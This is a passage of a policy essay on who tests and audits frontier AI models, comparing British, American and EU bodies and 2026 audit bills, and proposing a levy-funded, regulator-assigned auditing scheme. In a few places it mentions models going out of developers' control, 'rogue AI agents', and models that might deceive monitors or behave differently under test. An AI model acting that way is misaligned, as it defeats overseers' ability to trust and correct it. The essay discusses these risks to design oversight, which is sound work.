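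It is less clear how early the office can act. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules do not cover research, testing or development. The Commission rejects this. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AFP that it can enforce the law from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market, for instance through a cyberattack. Even if he is right, that power would apply only after the developer had lost control. It would not let the office routinely examine every model before release.

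Regulators with the legal power to test a model also need access to it. According to the same AFP report, carried by The New Indian Express, American export control orders delayed the EU's tests of Mythos by months, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Fining a developer for withholding access is little use if the US government has forbidden it to comply.

### Experts borrowed by the AI Office

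A scientific panel of up to 60 experts advises the AI Office on models and their risks. The panel can also send the Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, when it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU. Members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, may not take instructions from anyone, and must publicly declare their interests. Experts who carry out an evaluation under Article 92 must meet the same standard of independence, whether or not they sit on the panel.

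This rule would exclude a developer's employee or paid consultant. It is harder to apply to a researcher whose employer takes no fees from developers but relies on them for free use of models or permission to work inside the firms. Barring everyone in that position would exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models. The office could instead ask candidates to declare what access they have and what they would lose without it, and not assign them work involving the developer they depend on most. It has held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, which the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* also covers.

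The office also buys technical help. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of assistance on AI safety over three years. It divided the work into six parts, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and software for testing agents. The contractors model each risk and develop tests for it. About €3 million a year is enough for several small teams but is far below the British institute's budget. The Commission chooses and pays these contractors, which removes the most obvious pressure on them. But the organisations best qualified to bid are likely to work with developers too, so the screening questions about other clients still matter.

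The Commission had earlier hired consultants to help run the drafting of the code of practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the Act. In 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, objected that the consultancies had commercial interests in the field. One consultancy, Wavestone, helps companies adopt AI products, including Microsoft's. Another, Intellera, had become part of Accenture in 2024.

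In the Commission's defence, the consultants did not write the code. The Commission gave that job to 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs and published their successive drafts, which is good reason to doubt that a consultant inserted a convenient clause. The consultants may still have influenced the code, because anyone who helps to sort and summarise material from nearly 1,000 participants affects what the drafters notice. Wagner's work on agencies overwhelmed with documents suggests that this role deserves the same conflict checks as the drafting. However, the campaigners did not show that the consultants had changed the code, and the Commission could have settled much of the argument by publishing how it had checked the firms' other business.

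### An American supplier with its own ties

The American centre also gets outside help. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the data company Scale, in partnership with the centre, published DualChem, a set of tests that should help government agencies judge a model's risks in chemistry. A centre with $10 million a year would struggle to hire enough chemists to write such tests itself.

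But Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. The centre's own staff should therefore check the questions, keep some unpublished, and make sure that no developer has seen those in advance, although Meta's stake doesn't mean that the questions favour its models. The centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is taking a similar precaution with its new evaluation platform. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform grades models on data that NIST keeps exclusive.

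### The case for public auditors

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues argue for public testing by comparing the auditing systems of nine industries, including nuclear cybersecurity, aviation and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where accidents could be severe, risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and auditors needed sensitive information. Frontier AI seems to have all these features.

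Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the safety-critical tests, especially "white-box" and "grey-box" ones, in which the tester sees all or some of a model's inner workings. They say private firms under public oversight could run tests that use only a model's answers and audit a developer's management and security. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the US might need hundreds of staff for auditing.

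This study describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure whether the audits work. A country may also have put public staff in charge because of a disaster or public fear, not because they are better at auditing. Stein and colleagues call their staffing estimate rough. Their argument about incentives is stronger. A public body doesn't sell services to developers, and it can hold classified information about weapons that few private evaluators could lawfully see.

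### Pay and recruitment

The British institute pays its technical staff more than ordinary civil servants earn, but its top advertised package of £145,000 is still well below what a frontier developer can offer a leading researcher. The institute has less trouble funding more posts. If a specialist costs £200,000 a year with overheads, the £120 million in October's budget would pay for 600 person-years of work. The American centre is much less able to expand, since 40 people at $250,000 each would use its whole budget and leave nothing for computing.

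Many of the people who can test frontier AI learned how at the companies that develop it. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Because there are only about five leading developers, temporarily barring such recruits from testing their former employer's products can leave a team short of staff. If a third of a team of 12 had come from one company, only eight could test its next model.

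Movement the other way has already drawn criticism in Britain. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a senior role at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public research funder. The case shows how small the group of people advising governments and developers is, though it is not evidence that anyone influenced an evaluation, because ARIA does not test models.

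Developers have financial ties to government as well. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million for a British biosecurity laboratory, alongside £100 million from the government, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. The laboratory is separate from the AI Security Institute, but ministers control the institute, and needing the companies' money gives them a reason to avoid a public argument with either company. The companies could reduce this concern by paying the full sum into a trust at the start.

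### Political direction

A public body can be only as independent of developers as the government that oversees it. The American centre's director lost his job within days of his appointment in April. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now runs the centre as well. According to AP, officials asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Three senior officials were due to move to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information.

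A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters say that being closer to the president could also bring the centre more prominence and money, which is plausible for an agency this small. But critics told AP that the White House might alter or mute findings in deference to the industry, and the Commerce Department's scientific integrity rules, the usual protection against this, have become weaker. *NCME Signs Scientific Integrity Letter* (Stringer, 2026) describes a protest by scientific and professional organisations against recent changes to those rules.

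British ministers have also changed their institute's direction. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and emphasised risks to security, as he told Parliament in *Letter AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025). An elected government is entitled to set such priorities, but there is a danger if it also decides which results to release. The AI Office faces a different version of this problem because it is part of the European Commission, which also has to manage trade relations with Washington. Benifei has asked for the office to have operational independence as well as more technical staff.

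### Secrecy and speed

AP reports that the American centre has stopped publishing its findings and that in August Congress began asking why. Britain publishes far more but still withholds a lot. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister's refusal to give a "running commentary" on which models the British institute was testing. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

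Some of this secrecy is necessary. A report that explains how to get round the safeguards against biological weapons would help people who want to build them, and developers would share less if every trade secret became public. But secrecy also hides weak tests and suppressed findings. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out principles agreed by a network of public bodies from nine countries and the EU, including that others should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, but the network had not settled how much information to share. One reasonable compromise is to publish the result and the amount of testing immediately, publish the method after the developer has fixed the flaw, and let a parliamentary committee read the rest in private.

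The other common objection to public auditors is that they are too slow. Governments buy equipment and hire people slowly, while a developer may release several models a year. The British institute's record shows that a public body can keep up if it has money, special pay and early access. Access restrictions delayed the EU's tests of Mythos, and more efficient officials in Brussels could not have removed them. Giving testers the finished model a fixed period before its release would help more than faster hiring, although each week of testing would also delay useful products.

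### What the three bodies can do at the end of 2026

| Task | Alone | With outside help | Not at present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measure what an open-weight model can do | UK and US | EU, until its test environments are ready | |
| Retest a closed model already on sale | UK and US, within the access that customers get | EU | |
| Write tests for chemical and biological risks | UK, for some risks | US and EU, through partners and contractors | |
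| Attack the safeguards of an unreleased model | | UK and US, if the developer agrees | EU, as a routine check |
| Investigate a developer's training or an internal incident | | EU, with its legal powers and appointed experts, if the Act applies | UK and US, without the developer's consent |
| Order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model | EU | | UK and US bodies |
| Establish that a frontier model is safe | | | All three |

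The AI Office's entries are the least certain, because it has had its powers for only four months. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Office is discussing secure test environments with Anthropic and OpenAI. Completing them would quickly improve its column, because its staff could then repeat a contractor's tests, which they need to do before they can confidently reject a bad report.

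For Britain, a legal right of access would change more entries in the table than the additional £120 million would. Professional Security's *Budget comments* reports that the October budget also included £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. Without a power to demand logs and interview employees, its investigators would have to ask a developer for permission before investigating an incident there.

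## Writing audit laws for frontier AI developers

A law can require a developer to give an auditor access, whereas evaluators in Britain and America now need the developer's invitation. It can also specify who chooses the auditor, who pays, and who reads the report. The laws and bills of 2026 handle access fairly well, but they let the developer choose the auditor.

### The rules in force and proposed

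The most ambitious is a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte introduced it in July with sponsors from both parties, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as still in committee in September. The bill would create two kinds of audit:

- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would hire an auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework, the document that sets out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks.
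- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also retain a licensed verifier, a private body with a licence from the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough.

Under the bill, "good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. How much risk the public should accept is partly a political question, which the nuclear guides described earlier would leave to the regulator.

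The verifier would report at least every six months to the department and the developer at the same time, so a developer could comment on drafts but could not keep a bad report from the department. The department could demand the unredacted version and the evidence behind it. Even if Congress passed the bill this winter, the duty would probably not apply before the second half of 2028, because developers would have a year to comply after the department licensed the first verifier able to take on a client.

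The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year to hire an auditor annually from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires this, and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the law covers. The state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report, so officials may be unable to check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions.

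The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a voluntary pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers between October 2027 and March 2031. Each verifier proposes its own definition of acceptable risk. A company that passes can use the result as evidence if someone sues it over an injury or property damage, but not if the state takes action against it. The department has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the pilot begins.

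California passed two laws in September. The first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires anyone selling audits of compliance with the state's AI laws to join a public register starting in 2029. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit, but the final version bars them only during the audit. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), the agency responsible expected an earlier version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, the upper figure being equal to the entire budget of the American testing centre.

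California's governor approved the second bill, SB 813, on 9 September 2026, as Chapter 179 of that year's statutes, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A press release from the bill's author, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, confirms the signing. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that the bill failed, but it was describing a version that would have shielded certified developers from lawsuits. The signed law has no such shield. It requires a state agency to set criteria for verifiers by 2028 but does not require any developer to use one.

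Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that the EU's code of practice also calls for outside evaluators in some cases. The developer appoints the evaluator, but can go without one if its model is about as safe as one already assessed. It can also go without one if it searches and finds nobody qualified, so a shortage of evaluators weakens the rule.

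The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the least demanding. AP reported that six companies signed it on 29 September, promising internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The promise is voluntary, so a company could drop its auditor without breaking any law.

| Rule | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who licenses the auditor? | Who can dismiss the auditor? | Who receives the report? |
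| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer, but never by result | Nobody | Developer | Developer, which sends officials a redacted copy |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Developer | Presumably the developer | Commerce Department | Developer; the department can revoke the licence | Department and developer together |
| Connecticut pilot | Developer, if it takes part | Not stated | State, for up to five verifiers | Not stated; the state can withdraw approval | The state gets an annual report from each verifier |
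| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer, but never by result | Nobody | Developer | Developer, which sends the state a redacted copy |
| California AB 1405 | Client | Client, at a reasonable fee | The state registers auditors | Client; the state can strike auditors off | Client |
| California SB 813 | Developer, if it wants one | Developer, at market rates and never by result | State | Developer; the state can end the designation | Not stated |
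| EU code of practice | Developer | Usually the developer | Nobody | Developer | Developer, which passes it to the AI Office |
| White House Accord | Company | Company | Nobody | Company | Unclear |

Where the table lists the developer as able to dismiss the auditor, this is usually because the rule does not mention dismissal. Under such a rule, a developer could replace an auditor after one bad report and still comply.

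The rules also differ in what an auditor must check. In Illinois the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has kept promises it wrote itself, which is easy to do if they are vague. The FRONTIER Act's verifier would avoid this problem by also judging the promises themselves.

### The case for licensed verifiers

The idea of licensed verifiers comes largely from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets". Under her proposal, the government decides which safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball, a policy writer, proposed a version he compares to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, turned that version into model legislation, according to the Institute for Law and AI.

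Supporters argue that legislators know less about frontier models than developers do, and that any test legislators wrote into law would soon be out of date. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Private verifiers could also pay their staff more than government pay scales allow.

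One of the model's originators, a colleague of Fathom's staff, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. This is a good argument for outside verification, but it applies just as well if the government picks the verifier. Fathom takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers, so developers have not paid for its support of the model.

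The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, who would have a financial reason to be lenient. Evidence from pollution audits, bond ratings and vehicle tests makes this a serious worry.

Supporters reply that licensing and competition would keep verifiers honest. The FRONTIER Act would give licensing some force by requiring the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The requirement would not apply if the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it, so verifiers would have a good reason to put their doubts in writing. The bill also requires rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly study of whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

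### How much a licence can deter

The break-even condition from earlier gives a rough estimate of how likely revocation must be for the licence to keep a verifier honest. Suppose a verifier makes a profit of $2 million a year from each of three developers and expects to keep them for five years. At a discount rate of 8%, each client is worth about $8 million today. If an unfavourable report brings a 50% chance of losing the client, honesty costs the verifier $4 million on average. Losing the licence would cost it all three clients, or $24 million. Honesty therefore pays if a false report carries at least a 17% chance of revocation.

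A verifier with one client has only $8 million to lose, so its threshold is 50%. With five developers and three or four verifiers, many verifiers would have only one or two clients, so the risk of losing their licence would deter them less than in a larger market. Lawsuits would add little deterrence, because the FRONTIER Act makes verifiers immune from almost all claims over a catastrophe unless someone proves wilful misconduct.

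The department might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two other verifiers could take over the work. In Europe, strict oversight of medical-device certifiers quickly left too few qualified bodies.

Competition among verifiers would help if somebody could tell which ones were good, but catastrophes are too rare to show this. Suppose good oversight keeps the chance of a catastrophe at 0.5% a year for each of five developers, and lenient oversight lets it rise to 1%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would be 88% under good oversight and 78% under lenient oversight. The government would therefore learn very little from a clean record, while developers would notice at once which verifiers caused them trouble.

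Congress could reduce the problem by adding a sentence that lets a developer replace its verifier only with the department's consent. If this cut the chance of losing the client from 50% to 10%, the threshold for the verifier with three clients would fall from 17% to about 3%. However, the developer would still choose its first verifier and could pick a lenient one.

### Compulsory liability insurance

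The Institute for Law and AI would instead make developers buy liability insurance, so that the insurer assessing the risk could lose its own money if it underestimates it. The law would set a minimum amount of cover, and the insurer would inspect the developer before deciding what to charge.

Suppose the minimum coverage is $10 billion. If the insurer puts the chance of a full claim at one in 1,000 a year, it expects to pay out $10 million a year. If the true chance is one in 200, the average payout is $50 million a year. An inspector who missed the difference would lead the insurer to undercharge by about $40 million a year, so the insurer has a strong reason to hire a strict inspector. Few other proposals give whoever hires the inspector such a direct interest in finding faults.

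But an insurer with a $10 billion policy limit loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $500 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger one. This approach also requires developers to be legally liable for the harm. Koivula and Tlaie support insurance as a long-term aim, but warn that it is difficult because AI risks are systemic and global.

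Having only a handful of developers makes pricing even harder. Insurers usually learn what to charge from thousands of similar customers, but here they would have five, all of which might share the same flaw. Developers would be free to choose an insurer that charged too little, and that insurer could win business for years before its first claim. Insurers would also need to hire the same few evaluators as everyone else. Insurance therefore seems useful for harms of a few billion dollars, such as those from a large cyberattack, as long as the law makes insurers share their inspection reports with the regulator, but it cannot replace an audit for the worst risks.

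### A levy paid into a pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers each pay about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. In 2025 this would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, rotate them after a set period, and give them a protected way to report interference.

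Koivula and Tlaie's plan is weakest at its start, when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. With five contributors, the budget could shrink by a third if one company left after a bad assessment. A levy set in law would prevent companies from withdrawing their funding in this way.

Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the charge because some developers rent much of their computing power, so the capital spending appears in the accounts of the cloud company that owns the machines. The FRONTIER Act's definition of AI development spending works better because it counts money spent on developing, training and testing models, however the company records it.

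A fund could give evaluators steady income for several years, which would make it easier to hire and train people than a series of four-month pilots does. Developing qualified evaluators would still take time.

### Assignment by the regulator

Under the simplest form of assignment, the regulator would choose each developer's verifier, and the developer would still pay for the audit. But frontier AI lacks the large supply of auditors that Gujarat's random draw relied on. Suppose six organisations can audit a frontier developer, but three have close ties to that developer and another is fully booked. That leaves two, so the developer could guess the result of the draw half the time.

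Drawing evaluators at random from a published list, even a list of two, would still make it harder for officials to show favouritism. A government that chose evaluators freely could send a friendly one to a company it liked and a hostile one to a company it had quarrelled with. This is a real danger in the United States, where the White House has already taken a close interest in the testing centre's work.

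The FRONTIER Act already takes a small step towards assignment. The department could require an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, which would serve as a back-check. The bill doesn't require a different verifier to do this or specify who would pay. Congress should specify who pays and require a different verifier, because a verifier has little reason to contradict itself.

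### Four levels of assurance

A law should also specify how thorough an audit has to be. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions.

At level 1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company. This matches the best current practice. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements, and assesses risks across the whole company. The auditor relies even less on the company's word at level 3, and less still at level 4, where monitoring is continuous and the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company.

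Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. A legislature should therefore not promise the public that an audit will expose a developer determined to deceive. The FRONTIER Act would make verifiers certify that their reports omit nothing important, but a verifier at level 2 can't be sure that the developer showed it everything important.

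Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from industry. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Many of the contributors work for organisations that do such evaluations and might gain from a law requiring more of them, which makes their admission that levels 3 and 4 are out of reach more credible.

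Cooling-off periods can leave public testing bodies short of staff, and they would do the same to private auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest using consortia and subcontracting when no single organisation has all the expertise an audit needs. For example, a lead evaluator could hire a group that specialises in biological weapons risks, and the regulator could check each organisation separately for conflicts of interest.

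Brundage and colleagues also argue that audit findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A law could do this by suspending a report's validity whenever the developer releases a substantially changed model, until the auditor confirms or revises the findings.

### A worked provision

The following provision combines a levy with assignment and aims for level 2. All the sums are illustrative.

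1. **Levy.** Each developer that has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years pays 0.05% of its previous year's spending into a public fund. The law fixes the rate for five years.
2. **Assignment.** The regulator publishes a list of qualified evaluators. For each developer, it excludes any that sell the developer's products or earned more than 5% of their income from it in the past three years. It then draws a lead evaluator at random from those with the right skills. The developer can report a conflict or security problem but has no veto.
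3. **Term.** The evaluator serves for two years, and only the regulator can end the appointment early, with published reasons. The evaluator can't accept other work from the developer during the term or for two years afterwards.
4. **Access.** The evaluator sees what the developer's own risk staff see and can interview employees without a manager present. The fund pays for any use of the models, so that the evaluator does not depend on free access.
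5. **Questions.** The regulator sets a minimum list, and the evaluator can add to it.
6. **Report.** The evaluator sends the complete report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It reports an imminent danger within 72 hours. The developer has 14 days to correct factual errors and propose redactions, and the regulator decides on the redactions within 30 days.
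7. **Back-check.** A second evaluator repeats the results on which the main conclusions depend, without first seeing those conclusions. The regulator chooses which results to repeat.

Suppose five developers spend $60 billion, $50 billion, $40 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion a year on AI development. They would pay between $10 million and $30 million each, for a total of $100 million. The regulator could spend it like this:

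| Use | Yearly cost |
| --- | --- |
| Five audits at $10 million each | $50 million |
| Back-checks | $10 million |
| 30 regulatory staff at $300,000 each | $9 million |
| Computing, model use and secure workspaces | $11 million |
| Reserve for investigating incidents | $12 million |
| Training new evaluators | $8 million |
| **Total** | **$100 million** |

A budget of $10 million per audit would cover 25 people at $300,000 each and leave $2.5 million for other costs. Five audits would need 125 people, which is probably more than the field could supply at first, since METR's embedded team at Anthropic has six people. The regulator could start with ten people per developer, concentrate on the two most urgent risks, and charge half the levy. The first year's five audits would then cost $4 million each, or $20 million of the $50 million raised.

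If the exclusions leave only one suitable evaluator, the regulator could appoint it and double the back-checks. If they leave none, the regulator should use its own staff or borrow a team from a public expert body. A shortage of evaluators should not be a reason to skip the audit, as it can be under the EU code.

Developers would object that the regulator might assign them an auditor who is incompetent or careless with secrets. Entry standards, security checks and the right to report problems would partly address this concern. Developers could also complain that large companies pay for audits of smaller ones. The largest developer in this example would pay $30 million, three times the cost of its own audit, but some of that money would fund back-checks and incident investigations that also protect it from a rival's accident.

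The evaluator would lose little by writing an unfavorable report, because the developer could not fire the evaluator, cut its fee or offer it work soon afterwards. The evaluator might still be lenient with a developer that could hire its staff later. The regulator could limit this by barring people who worked on an audit from joining the developer for a year, as California's AB 1405 once proposed.

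### The staff needed to read the result

Thirty staff would give the regulator six people per developer. If each developer receives two reports a year, they would have ten to read, along with the evidence, the back-checks and the disputes over redactions. This is one way to divide the posts:

| Staff | Number | What they would do with a report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-learning engineers | 8 | Rerun selected tests, read the logs, and judge whether the evaluator tried hard enough to find dangerous abilities |
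| Cybersecurity specialists | 6 | Check the attack tests and the protection of the model's weights |
| Specialists in loss of control | 4 | Assess whether a model could deceive its monitors or behave differently under test |
| Chemical and biological weapons specialists with security clearance | 4 | Judge whether a model's answers would help an attacker, using evidence too dangerous to publish |
| Investigators | 3 | Trace incidents through internal records and interview employees |
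| Statisticians | 2 | Work out what the samples can and cannot rule out |
| Lawyers | 2 | Enforce access and rule on redactions |
| Conflict-of-interest officer with accounting skills | 1 | Check evaluators' clients, income and investments |

The regulator should hire most of these people before the first audit begins, because they have to choose the qualified evaluators and write the minimum questions. If it can fill only half the posts by then, it should audit fewer risks in the first year.
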